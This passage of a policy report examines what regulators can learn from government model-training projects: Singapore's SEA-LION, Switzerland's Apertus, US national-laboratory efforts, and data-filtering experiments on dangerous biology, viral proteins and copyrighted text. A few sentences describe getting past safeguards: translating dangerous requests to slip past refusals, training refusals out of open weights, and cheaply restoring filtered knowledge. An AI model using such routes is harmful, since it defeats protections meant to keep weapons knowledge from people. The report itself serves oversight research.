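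However, they also expect training costs to keep falling, perhaps fast enough for a government to buy now and build in a few years. Falling costs weaken the case for starting early, but more for large projects than for small ones. Suppose that assembling a team costs $2 million today and $4 million next year, while the price of computing halves. A large project that needs $10 million of computing at today's prices would cost $12 million in total if started now, or $9 million next year. A small project that needs $2 million of computing would cost $4 million now, or $5 million next year. With these invented figures, a government should start the small project now and postpone the large one. Singapore has more or less done this, except that it hasn't returned to train a large model from scratch.

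Lu and colleagues don't measure how quickly capability debt builds up. Several of them also run programmes of this kind, which gives them a reason to value the experience highly. They are more convincing when they advise against their own line of work, arguing that full pretraining is expensive and needs scarce staff, so a government short of money or qualified people should usually adapt an open model.

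A regulator needs to keep understanding training methods as they change, but it doesn't need to keep open the option of training a national model. Small pilots and home-made tests would both help it keep up, as long as they continue. SEA-LION's releases since 2023 have all started from other people's models, so the team's experience of training one from scratch is already three years old.

### Switzerland finds a use for its supercomputer

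Switzerland already had Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer in Lugano, when its project to train a large model began. Alps has 10,752 AI chips, and researchers wanted to know whether it could handle work on the scale of the AI companies'. They also wanted to show that a public team could train such a model openly while respecting the owners of the text it learned from.

Lu and colleagues list the chips as H200s, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who did the training, identify them as GH200s, which combine an AI chip with an ordinary processor. The team used up to 4,096 of them to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. A common rule of thumb estimates the arithmetic in a training run as six operations per parameter per token:

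6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The team's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴.

The team's figure of 6 million GPU-hours leaves out failures, downtime and the slow early period. The team estimates that repeating the run would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips including overheads, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. A regulator who receives such a figure from a company should ask whether it includes failures.

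The data rules were the most unusual part of the project. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to keep out. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they copy a page, so a later objection doesn't remove text they already have. The Swiss team collected the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language sites and the million non-English sites that supplied the most text. If a site blocked AI crawlers at that point, the team deleted its text from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others. Researchers on the project ran separate experiments on how such losses affect a model.

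The team also included only computer code with permissive licences, replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and discarded the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages. These rules are narrower than the word "compliant" suggests. The team treated a site's text as usable if it could not reach a robots.txt file there. The search for personal data could find email addresses but not names, and the team skipped code and maths because the search raised too many false alarms there. The toxicity filter covered only nine of the 1,811 languages in the collection. Anyone who had written these filters would know to ask a company about the same gaps.

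To stop the model from reciting its training text, the team used a method called Goldfish loss. Normally every token counts towards the error that training tries to reduce. Goldfish loss leaves out about 2% of them:

error = −(1/*n*) × Σ *Gᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to token *i*, *Gᵢ* is 0 if the program hides that token and 1 if it doesn't, and *n* is the number of tokens it doesn't hide. The model isn't trained to predict the hidden tokens, so it should make a mistake when it reaches one in a memorised passage. The program chooses which tokens to hide based on the 50 tokens before each one, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps were random, the model would eventually learn the whole passage from repeated copies.

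The team tested this by planting extracts from old books in the training text, some once and others up to 128 times, and later asking the model to continue them. On average, it reproduced them no better than extracts that weren't in the training text. It closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 test passages, and all 22 came from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web contains many copies of these works with slightly different layouts, and even a moved line break can change which tokens the program hides. An outside tester couldn't run this experiment on a company's finished model, because it requires control over what goes into the training text and how often.

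The Swiss AI Initiative, the partnership behind Apertus, released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Like Singapore, it started from an existing model, in this case its own. The team's slides for SAMS (2026) give a new total of 17 trillion tokens for the larger size. The update added images, sound and a reasoning mode. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is to provide AI that organisations can trust and build on, not to compete with companies' frontier models. Swissinfo reports that the team plans version 2.0 for 2027 and that people disagree about how much of the country's public computing the project should use.

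The team now describes its data more cautiously. The Swiss AI Initiative's earlier home page, *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, presented Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements". The newer one, *Open weights, open data, open science*, mentions only "a range of innovative techniques" for respecting opt-outs and protecting personal data. *Apertus v1.5*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, graded the public summary of that version's training data between C and C+, which shows that a developer can publish its whole data pipeline and still give overseers a mediocre summary of it.

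### What went wrong in the Swiss run

The training was more stable than Hernández-Cano and colleagues had expected for such a long run. Most of the problems were with the computer. Slow storage delayed the chips' work until the team moved its data to faster drives. A bug in Nvidia's driver software repeatedly interrupted some of the processors, so engineers turned off the feature responsible. They also patched a fault in the Linux operating system that was crashing parts of the machine. Because a GH200's two processors can use each other's memory, the operating system sometimes took memory that the training program needed. The engineers wrote a check that excluded any part of the machine where less than 90% of the AI chips' memory was free.

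With failures every few hours, the team saved the model every 250 training steps. At the speed it reports for 4,096 chips, 250 steps take about 24 minutes. An average crash would therefore destroy 12 minutes of work, or about 800 GPU-hours, not counting the time to restart.

The team also made a mistake by switching part of the calculation from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but made training about 26% faster. Training seemed to go well for roughly 300 billion tokens, and then the model's error rose sharply. The team went back to an earlier copy of the model and to 16-bit numbers.

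Another problem remains unexplained. Towards the end of pretraining, developers usually reduce the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, and the error then falls faster. This happened with the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, but hardly at all with the larger one. The team suspects that it set the larger model's learning rate too low from the beginning, at about a tenth of the smaller model's, but it did not have time to try other values at full size.

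The team has published all of this, so an official can read about the 8-bit failure in a few minutes, but that won't give them the judgement to spot the next such failure.

### Which lessons would help a regulator?

The table sorts the main lessons by their use to somebody who oversees AI companies and doesn't plan to build a model.

| Lesson | Team | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Good training software can double efficiency, and nobody sells it ready-made for the largest runs | Lu and colleagues, for both | Some: a company's number of chips is a poor guide to how much training it can do |
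| Drivers, storage and memory need fixes particular to the machine | Switzerland | Almost none |
| Proven designs are safer than new ones | Lu and colleagues, for both | Little |
| Owners of text raised their prices after lawsuits against AI companies | Singapore | High, for anyone writing copyright rules |
| Turning data principles into working filters takes a long time | Switzerland | High: it shows which choices a vague rule leaves to developers |
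| A poor tokenizer can hold a language back even when there is plenty of text | Singapore | Some: it is a reason to test languages separately |
| Some languages had no good tests | Singapore | High |

The Swiss team went against the advice about proven designs. It used a method of adjusting parameters that nobody had tried on a 70-billion-parameter language model, along with several other changes. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, the new recipe needed 30–40% fewer tokens than a standard one to reach the same error. The team didn't have the resources to repeat the 70-billion-parameter run with the standard recipe, so it doesn't know how much it saved at full size.

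Singapore's work on tests is easier for a regulator to use. The team found no good tests for Lao or Khmer, or for longer conversations in Malay and Tagalog, so it had to create them. It asks native speakers to write or check the questions, because translated ones can miss local meanings. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8*, the team now runs every test eight times, because a model can answer the same question differently. It has also added a test of whether models recognise culturally inappropriate requests. Lu and colleagues warn that using another AI model to mark the answers is circular, because if no model is good at Khmer, none can mark Khmer answers reliably.

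The Swiss team had a similar difficulty with safety. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that most safety research covers only English, and that translating a dangerous request can get around a model's refusals. They used the multilingual tests they could find, but these covered only a fraction of the languages in the training text. They also decided not to make the model resist deliberate attempts to defeat its refusals, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusals away. They leave that protection to whoever runs the model as a service. This gives regulators a practical reason to put some duties on the operator of an open model as well as on its developer.

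Most of the lessons that would help a regulator concern data and testing, and learning them didn't require a 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller Apertus model gave the same result in the memorisation experiment, and Singapore could have written its Khmer tests without training anything. From the largest run, the team mostly learned how to do large runs on Alps, which will be valuable for Apertus 2.0 but of little use to a regulator.

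### Where the knowledge went

These accounts contain no evidence that either team's knowledge reached the bodies that oversee AI in Singapore or Switzerland. Lu and colleagues describe both programmes from the inside and don't mention a regulator that hired anyone from the teams, sent staff to work with them or used their findings. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the paper on version 3, lists only AI Singapore and two universities as affiliations. Team members may have advised regulators informally, especially in countries this small, but the teams haven't described doing so.

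In Switzerland, the knowledge has mostly gone to other builders and to users. Swissinfo reports about 70 outside uses of Apertus and more than 100 models derived from it. The canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, and the canton's migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages. This use doesn't involve overseeing AI companies. Two lawyers who advised the project have also written an assessment of how Swiss law applies to training data, which a regulator could use.

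Singapore has a more organised way of passing on what it knows. AI Singapore's *Pinnacle AI Industry Programme* is a course with two months of theory and four months of practical work on SEA-LION. Its partners are Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, Nvidia, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry. The course is for companies that want their own experts. Singapore's ministers talk about AI skills in similar terms. Tan (2025), in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, called for people who understand both AI and their own profession, so that they can apply the technology to business needs.

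IMDA's part in the course is the closest documented link between either programme and a regulator, but there is no sign that IMDA has sent its own staff, which it could do at little cost. Four months of work on SEA-LION would give the regulator an inspector who had filtered training text, watched a training run and written tests in a language that the companies had neglected, though it wouldn't make that person an expert in frontier models.

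## What are American national laboratories training, and who learns from it?

In Singapore and Switzerland, the people who built the models had few visible ties to the officials who oversee AI. The United States might do better, because it already has government laboratories whose scientists advise officials on dangerous technology. The Department of Energy (DOE) has 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, while Argonne and Oak Ridge mostly do unclassified research. Contractors run all but one of the laboratories, so most of the scientists are not civil servants, though they do public work and many hold security clearances.

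The laboratories also have large supercomputers. Argonne's Aurora has 10,624 nodes with six AI chips each. That is nearly 64,000 chips, about six times as many as Switzerland's Alps supercomputer has. Aurora was the second-fastest computer in the world in June 2024, according to *Scaling MPI Applications on Aurora* (2025). If the US government ever trains a large model itself, it will probably do so at one of these laboratories.

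So far they have finished only small language models, and companies do much of the work on the larger ones.

| Project | The laboratories' part | The companies' part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge's trials on Frontier, 2023 | Ran the tests | AMD made the chips; Nvidia and Microsoft wrote the original software | Speed tests only |
| AuroraGPT, Argonne | Trains the models | Intel made the chips and helps with software | Models of 2 and 7 billion parameters finished; two 20-billion runs unfinished in August 2026 |
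| Genesis-Science-1 | Choose problems, supply data, test the result | Arcee finds the computing and does the training | Release planned for late 2026 |

### Oak Ridge tries a trillion parameters

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) tested how well Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer could train models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Training the largest model takes at least 14 terabytes of memory. Each of Frontier's processors has 64 gigabytes, so the team had to spread one copy of the model over more than 200 of them. The team also had to convert software written for Nvidia chips to run on Frontier's AMD chips.

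The trillion-parameter model ran at 32% of the processors' theoretical top speed, and the smallest model at 38%. Efficiency did not fall as the team scaled up to 3,072 processors and increased the work in proportion. These were good results for an unfamiliar kind of chip, but the team never meant to finish training any of the models.

The team estimated that training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Each processor can do at most 191.5 trillion operations a second, so the 3,072 processors in the largest test would have needed

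1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3,072 × 191.5 × 10¹² × 0.32) ≈ 640 million seconds

or about 20 years. Frontier has many more processors than that, but the trials show only that a national laboratory could run such a model's training for a short time at a reasonable speed. They produced no trillion-parameter model for anyone to study.

### AuroraGPT gets smaller

AuroraGPT was also planned as a very large model. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described an early plan for a trillion-parameter "ScienceGPT". Argonne National Laboratory's *Project Overview* dates the project's start to March 2024, and Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* lists planned sizes from 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The facility says it adapted the model's design from Meta's Llama 3.

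In August, Foreman (2026) reported in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* that the team had since finished two training runs of a 2-billion-parameter model, the longer one on 7.77 trillion tokens. Two runs with 20 billion parameters had processed 13% and 3% of their planned text. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the longest run took about 9 × 10²² operations, roughly one seventieth of what the Swiss team used for Apertus.

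AuroraGPT has had fewer resources than its publicity suggested. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025) describes the effort as an internal project that Argonne pays for from its own research fund. Its long training run used 256 of Aurora's nodes, about 2% of the machine.

Argonne's most distinctive contribution was meant to be its data. Thakur describes plans to collect about 100 million scientific papers and to turn experimental records into sentences that a language model can read. The team has built software to extract text from PDFs and remove duplicates. But *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (Foreman, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) lists the data used in the long run, and none of it is Argonne's own. The first 7 trillion tokens came from two collections published by Ai2, and the rest was maths and code from Nvidia. The team has therefore learned a lot about running a training job, but rather less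 from this run about choosing training data, which would be more useful for a regulator to understand.

Argonne's scheduling rules make training harder. DOE's main programme for awarding supercomputer time favours jobs that use at least a fifth of a machine, which on Aurora means about 2,000 nodes. Physicists' simulations can often use that many. A language model is trained on one batch of text at a time, with its parameters adjusted after each batch, and the usual way to use more chips is to make the batches bigger. Up to a point, doubling the batch size halves the number of batches needed. Past that point, the extra text is mostly wasted and training becomes unstable. Foreman and colleagues say that following the rule leads to bad models.

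The team tried three methods of adjusting the 80-billion-parameter model's parameters, but the calculations broke down almost immediately, at steps 5, 9 and 14. The last attempt alone used about 6,100 node-hours, or nearly 37,000 GPU-hours. In June the team didn't know whether the methods or the limited precision of 16-bit numbers was to blame, but by August Foreman had concluded that the precision was the cause.

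### What a training log can hide

Two of the team's other mistakes would interest anyone who has to read a company's training records. In one, the model's error fell as expected, but its test scores showed almost no learning. For more than 17,000 training steps, it scored about 27% on a set of easy science questions, no better than guessing.

The cause was rounding. Some of the model's parameters start at exactly 1. Each training step would have changed them by about 0.000016, but near 1 the 16-bit format the team was using can only represent numbers about 0.008 apart. Every change was lost to rounding, so these parameters stayed at 1 while others, which started closer to zero, trained normally. After the team began storing the parameters in 32 bits, a 20-billion-parameter model reached 44% on the same questions within 800 steps.

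The other fault made the error look far too low. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to each of the 256,128 tokens in AuroraGPT's vocabulary, so its first error should be about log₂ 256,128, or 18 bits. The logged figure was equivalent to 1.5 bits. A software update had stopped the program from adding up results across 12 groups of chips, so it reported a twelfth of the true figure. The model was training correctly and the error curve had the right shape, but the team caught the fault because it had an earlier run to compare with.

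Officials can use both lessons without making the same mistakes. A falling error curve is weak evidence that a model is learning what its developer claims, so officials should ask for test scores from several points in the training run. If they know the size of the model's vocabulary, they can also check whether the first error value in the training log is plausible.

The team can also help answer a question from the earlier dispute about dangerous data: how much do two runs differ by chance? It trained the 2-billion-parameter model once with its old software and once with its new software. At the same number of tokens, the errors differed by about 0.03 bits, which the team considers normal variation between runs. If a developer complained that filtering had raised the error by 0.01 bits, that increase would be smaller than the difference between these two runs. One pair of small models can't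 settle the question for large ones, which may vary less, but it is a better starting point than the developer's word.

Intel's engineers have learned from Aurora too. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an all-Intel team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens there. The team also started training a 220-billion-parameter model but stopped after 100 billion tokens, because they only wanted to show that the machine could handle it. Intel, which made Aurora's chips, therefore has some of the best knowledge of how to train models on this public computer.

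### The Genesis Mission hands the training to companies

In November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's effort to double the productivity of American science within a decade with AI. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts its size at $5 billion. DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. The weapons laboratories Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

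Its first open-weight language model is Genesis-Science-1, which DOE is developing with Arcee, an American company that trains open models. Arcee's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a planned model of around a trillion parameters, built on the next generation of Arcee's models and due for release before the end of the year. Arcee has secured the computing power and will train and post-train the model. DOE's scientists will decide which problems are worth solving, supply data and realistic tasks, and judge whether the model's work is sound.

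This division of work makes sense for science, because Arcee has already trained a 400-billion-parameter model and a physicist knows better than Arcee whether a simulation has gone wrong. But it's close to the opposite of what the advocates of learning by building want. The company will make the decisions about learning rates, data mixes and failed runs, and the government will learn mostly about testing. Some knowledge may still pass between them, since the Department of Energy (2026) says outside contributors will work with the researchers who build and evaluate the models and will get early access for testing. But contributors hand over material in particular forms, such as scientific text or scored tasks, and the first group had only two weeks between the application and delivery deadlines.

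The rest of Genesis depends even more on the largest companies. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* promises frontier models tuned for the department and its nuclear weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It also describes agents built on American companies' best models. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits.

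### Models for science and models for understanding AI

All these projects exist to help scientists, and some of them don't train language models. *AERIS* (2025), for example, describes a model of the Earth's weather and climate that Argonne trained on Aurora. Its builders learned how to run a large training job. But a weather model can't refuse a request, deceive a user or explain how to make a poison, so an overseer would learn little from it about the behaviour that worries governments.

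AuroraGPT comes closer. One of its aims, according to Thakur, is to "enhance understanding" of powerful models for science, and one of its working groups deals with evaluation and safety. The group plans to use WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful in making biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A team that controls the training text and saves checkpoints could also find out when a model acquires such knowledge, and from which documents. Argonne has nearly everything it needs for that experiment, but AuroraGPT is intended to produce datasets, software and models for researchers.

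The laboratories have also tested companies' models on a large scale, which did not require them to train their own. On 28 February 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic more than 2,800 difficult problems and assessed over 15,000 answers. The organisers wanted to understand how such models might affect science and national security, but they also wanted to help the companies improve their products, and OpenAI's staff were present.

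### From the laboratory to the overseer

The laboratories matter most to oversight where the right answers are secret. If a model describes how to build part of a nuclear weapon, a weapons designer with a clearance can tell whether the description would work. Most testers can't, and a company can't simply hire someone to tell it. The NNSA has used this expertise to test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks, and in 2025 the two announced a filter that flags worrying conversations about nuclear weapons.

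Biology is different, because much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers. The laboratories still have biologists who can say which step in a procedure is difficult, and whether a model's advice would get a novice past it. In both fields the laboratories' expertise is in weapons, and they could have it even if no laboratory had ever trained a language model.

The officials most likely to need their findings work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. In November 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it set up a taskforce to study national-security risks from AI, with DOE and ten of its laboratories as founding members. A month earlier, Lockwood notes, a presidential memorandum had directed agencies to report every year on whether frontier models could help spread nuclear, radiological,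 chemical or biological weapons. Lockwood thought the memorandum lacked a means of enforcement but was at least a starting point.

These arrangements let knowledge about weapons reach the people who assess models. They may not pass on what Foreman's team knows about training, because a taskforce that compares test results may never ask how a developer's error curve could mislead it. The team has mostly taught other people who build models. Foreman gave the August talk to people who knew supercomputers but were new to training language models. Argonne also belongs to the Trillion Parameter Consortium, whose members include AI Singapore, Ai2 and the Swiss supercomputing centre. CAISI's staff could learn a good deal from the slides, and more from spending a few months with the team.

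The White House's new AI task force has closer ties to the intelligence agencies than to the national laboratories. President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). It will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It is unclear whether the force will want a government model.

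### Are the laboratories the right home?

Few places where a government could train models for oversight are better equipped than a national laboratory. The government could give a laboratory team secret material that no university should have, and let the team study how a model behaves after exposure to it. The laboratories are also unlikely to lack computing power. WWT's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes two new Nvidia machines for Argonne, one with 10,000 chips and a later one with 100,000, whereas the Swiss team used at most 4,096.

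Lockwood, who left one of DOE's computing centres for Microsoft, thinks the government has already lost its chance to lead in AI but still has a special interest in areas such as trustworthiness, safety and security. That is a reason for the laboratories to study models without trying to match the companies' best ones.

The laboratories' scientific mission is a bigger obstacle than their equipment. A team that asked for a month on Aurora to train the same model with and without dangerous text would compete with fusion and climate researchers but have no scientific discovery to offer. AI already causes arguments over money at DOE. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission. Work for CAISI would probably get the lowest priority unless it had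 its own budget.

The laboratories are also slow by the industry's standards. Lockwood says scientists can wait another six to twelve months for a late supercomputer, while AI companies make fortunes on lead times measured in months. Aurora entered service in 2024 with Intel's first data-centre chip of its kind, and when AuroraGPT began, only one suitable training program worked on it at scale. The team later moved to a newer program, which changes so fast that the team had to bring in outside updates 46 times in seven weeks. Much of what the team learned concerns Intel's chips, which few frontier developers use for training. The new Nvidia machines should make its experience more relevant to that of the companies, but also make Argonne more dependent on Nvidia.

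The laboratories' dependence on AI companies matters more when they also test those companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic supply Genesis with tools and credits, and DOE's scientists may have to report that a model from one of them is dangerous. DOE would also be judging a technology it has promised will transform American science, a conflict of roles like the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s. The work could still stay at the laboratories. CAISI could pay for a small team at Argonne, choose its experiments and receive its results directly, so that the team's funding didn't depend on Genesis or its partners. Lockwood suggests joint appointments to help the government attract technical staff who could earn more in industry. Here they would also let people who have seen training runs fail work alongside those who read the companies' reports.

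## Can small models trained for research answer policy questions?

A team like the one CAISI could fund at Argonne could train a small model from scratch purely as an experiment, with no plan to turn it into a product. Since 2024, public bodies in Britain, Norway and Switzerland have taken part in four such studies. Each team wanted to know how a particular kind of training material affects a model, and in Norway the government itself had asked the question.

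### Training with and without

An official could test a commercial model for years without finding out what newspapers had contributed to it. The model has either read them or it hasn't, and no second copy exists with the opposite history. Researchers get round this by training both:

effect of the text = score with the text − score without it

Everything else has to stay the same, including the model's size, its settings and the number of training tokens. The last is difficult because removing text leaves fewer tokens to train on. Researchers can make up the difference by training the second model on some of the remaining text twice, but this isn't perfect, since a model learns less from a page the second time.

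Another version uses less compute. The team takes a single model that has not been trained on the disputed text and runs only the last stretch of training twice, once with the text and once without. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025), a Swiss study of websites that refuse AI crawlers, used both versions and treated the lower-compute one as an approximation.

Developers can suppress a finished model's knowledge of a subject in several ways, but the knowledge tends to come back. The model may therefore behave quite differently from one that was never trained on the material, so suppression is no substitute for leaving the material out of training.

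### Leaving out dangerous biology

The developer in the earlier example said that removing dangerous laboratory instructions from the training text would ruin the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested a very similar claim in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

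The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. It trained one on all the data and the others on data filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology, meaning research that could help people cause disease as well as cure it. Another AI model compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology documents, and the filter removed any training document that contained at least two of them. This removed more than 8% of the documents in the main collection. For the last 50 billion tokens, the team also tried a gentler filter, which used a small classifier to check the documents flagged by the word list and restore those it judged harmless. That cut the share removed at this stage from about 9% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

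The team tested the models on the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Argonne's group also plans to use, but found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. It therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also made a harder version that measures the probability the model assigns to each choice without showing it the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

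In the earlier example, the filter removed 2% of the harmless text, which alone might have damaged the model. The real filter was less accurate. Its classifier judged nearly half of what the word list caught in the final stage to be harmless, yet the team saw no damage outside biology. A regulator can now ask a developer who says filtering would ruin its model why that model should be different. O'Brien and colleagues also noticed that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their training text, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Any regulator could ask them for those details now.

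The team also expected that adding deliberately false biology to the training text would protect the model further, because Anthropic had reported success with a similar idea on a smaller scale. It didn't help, and it often raised the model's score on the test. The researchers suspect that the fake documents made the model better at guessing. Without this experiment, an official who had read about the idea might well have recommended it.

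O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, so a chatbot with web search needs other safeguards too. Filtering also seems to work for removing knowledge but not tendencies such as rudeness. Other researchers had trained small models without toxic text, and some of these were easier to manipulate than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can learn rudeness from almost any part of its training data. If they are right, a law that told developers to remove all "harmful" text would work for some harms and backfire for others.

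The models were weak for their size. The team stopped training once the models could answer half the questions on the standard biology test, which covers harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The team also never taught them to hold a conversation. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have affected the models in ways that standard tests don't detect.

### The effect grows with size, but doesn't last

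Researchers need models of several sizes to tell whether filtering training data matters more or less as models grow. AISI studied this question with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the University of Oxford and others. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on proteins instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns by predicting hidden ones, much as a chatbot learns by predicting the next word. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations. Developers usually publish the parameters, and some have left viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution.

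Researchers had studied Evo 2, a published genetic model whose developers left many viruses out of its training data. But they couldn't say how much leaving them out had achieved, because nobody had a version of Evo 2 trained on those viruses for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. For all but the largest size, they also tried narrower filters, such as one that removed only viruses that infect humans.

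Filtering worked as intended. At 650 million parameters, it raised the error on viral proteins by roughly half a bit per amino acid. The error on other proteins changed by about a hundredth of a bit at most, whatever the model's size. But in the largest model, a single family of viruses accounted for about three-quarters of the increase on viral proteins, so an average score could misrepresent how well the filter worked on other viruses.

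Filtering viral proteins out of the training data had no clear effect on how well the three smaller models predicted viral mutations, but it had a clear effect on the two larger ones. A team that had stopped at 150 million parameters would have concluded that viral proteins made no difference, because smaller models learn less from their training data. Between the smallest size and the largest, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting viral mutations. The filtered models improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. An experiment with only very small models can therefore miss an effect, so a regulator who commissions one should ask for several sizes.

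The protection was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the lost ability would take less than $100 of computing, both for the largest model and for the model in *Deep Ignorance*, though the cost rose with model size. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their filtered models resisted tampering more than ten times as well as models protected only by post-training. Both findings can be true, because ten times a very small cost is still small. The estimates leave out the expertise and material that somebody would need, which may be harder to get than the computing.

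The right policy therefore depends on who holds the parameters. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, outsiders can't retrain it freely, and filtering could be a useful layer of protection. If the company plans to publish the parameters, a regulator shouldn't accept filtering alone as proof that publication is safe. In both cases the finished model would score low on a test about viruses, but the regulator couldn't tell from the result how long the score would stay low.

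### The cost of a website's refusal

Britain's two studies were about danger, but the same method works for copyright. The Apertus team removed text from its training data if it came from websites that block AI crawlers. A company that wants to keep such text could easily claim that it is necessary for a good model.

Fan and colleagues tested how excluding sites that refuse AI crawlers affects models with 1.5 billion parameters. They started with a large collection of educational English web pages and removed every site that was refusing AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut 8% of the tokens, with the largest losses among news, science and health sites. They then trained one model on 100 billion tokens from the full collection and another on 100 billion from the reduced one. Across ten general tests, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5% and the model trained on the reduced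 one averaged 42.8%.

The second model wasn't really better. Its lead depended on one test, on which guessing gets about half the answers right and the two models happened to differ by more than five points. Without that test, the second model would have been about 0.3 points behind. The gap is tiny either way, and anyone who quotes such figures in a dispute should look at the individual test results first.

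The team then removed 1,158 news publishers, and the average score hardly changed. Scores on questions about changing facts and political claims didn't fall either. Fan and colleagues think that other websites had republished the news. They searched for long passages that matched the New York Times and found that honouring the refusals had reduced the share of documents containing one by only about a quarter. Blocking crawlers keeps a publisher's own pages out of the training text but not the copies on other sites, so lawmakers who want to give publishers a real right of refusal will have to deal with those copies.

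The result was different for medicine. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites, then continued training separate copies on different sets of 100 billion tokens. The copy trained with the blocked medical sites put back scored 63.0% on a test of biomedical research, compared with 61.4% without them. Adding news or science sites instead changed the score by no more than 0.2 points, so the medical gain probably wasn't chance. The gain on this test didn't appear when the team repeated the experiment with a model trained on far less text. As with the proteins, a shorter experiment would have wrongly suggested that leaving out the blocked sites made no difference.

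The model that respected the refusals also did worse on facts from tables and lists, and was easier to mislead with altered facts. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers honour the refusals, but they don't know whether the gap would grow in larger models or if more sites refused. They had a reason to hope for a small gap, since one of them, Imanol Schlag, helps lead Apertus.

### Norway asks what its newspapers are worth

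In Norway, newspapers seemed to matter much more. In November 2023, the organisation that represents Norwegian rights-holders demanded that the government pay for the use of their work in training AI. The government wanted some evidence for designing a payment scheme, so it told the National Library to find out what that work contributed. The library brought in the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, and they had six months to complete the study.

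The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) reports that the partners trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters. They trained two from scratch, one with copyrighted Norwegian text and one without. They trained another two on the same collections, but started from a model by the French company Mistral. For nine more, they took the from-scratch model trained without copyrighted text and trained it further on one additional kind of text each. The last four were versions of the first four trained to follow instructions. There were few tests for Norwegian, so the partners also had to assemble a set of 28 tasks.

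Among the models that started from scratch, the one trained on everything scored 6.7% higher on average than the one without copyrighted text. The extra helpings suggested where the benefit came from:

| Text added | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and non-fiction books | +6.5% |
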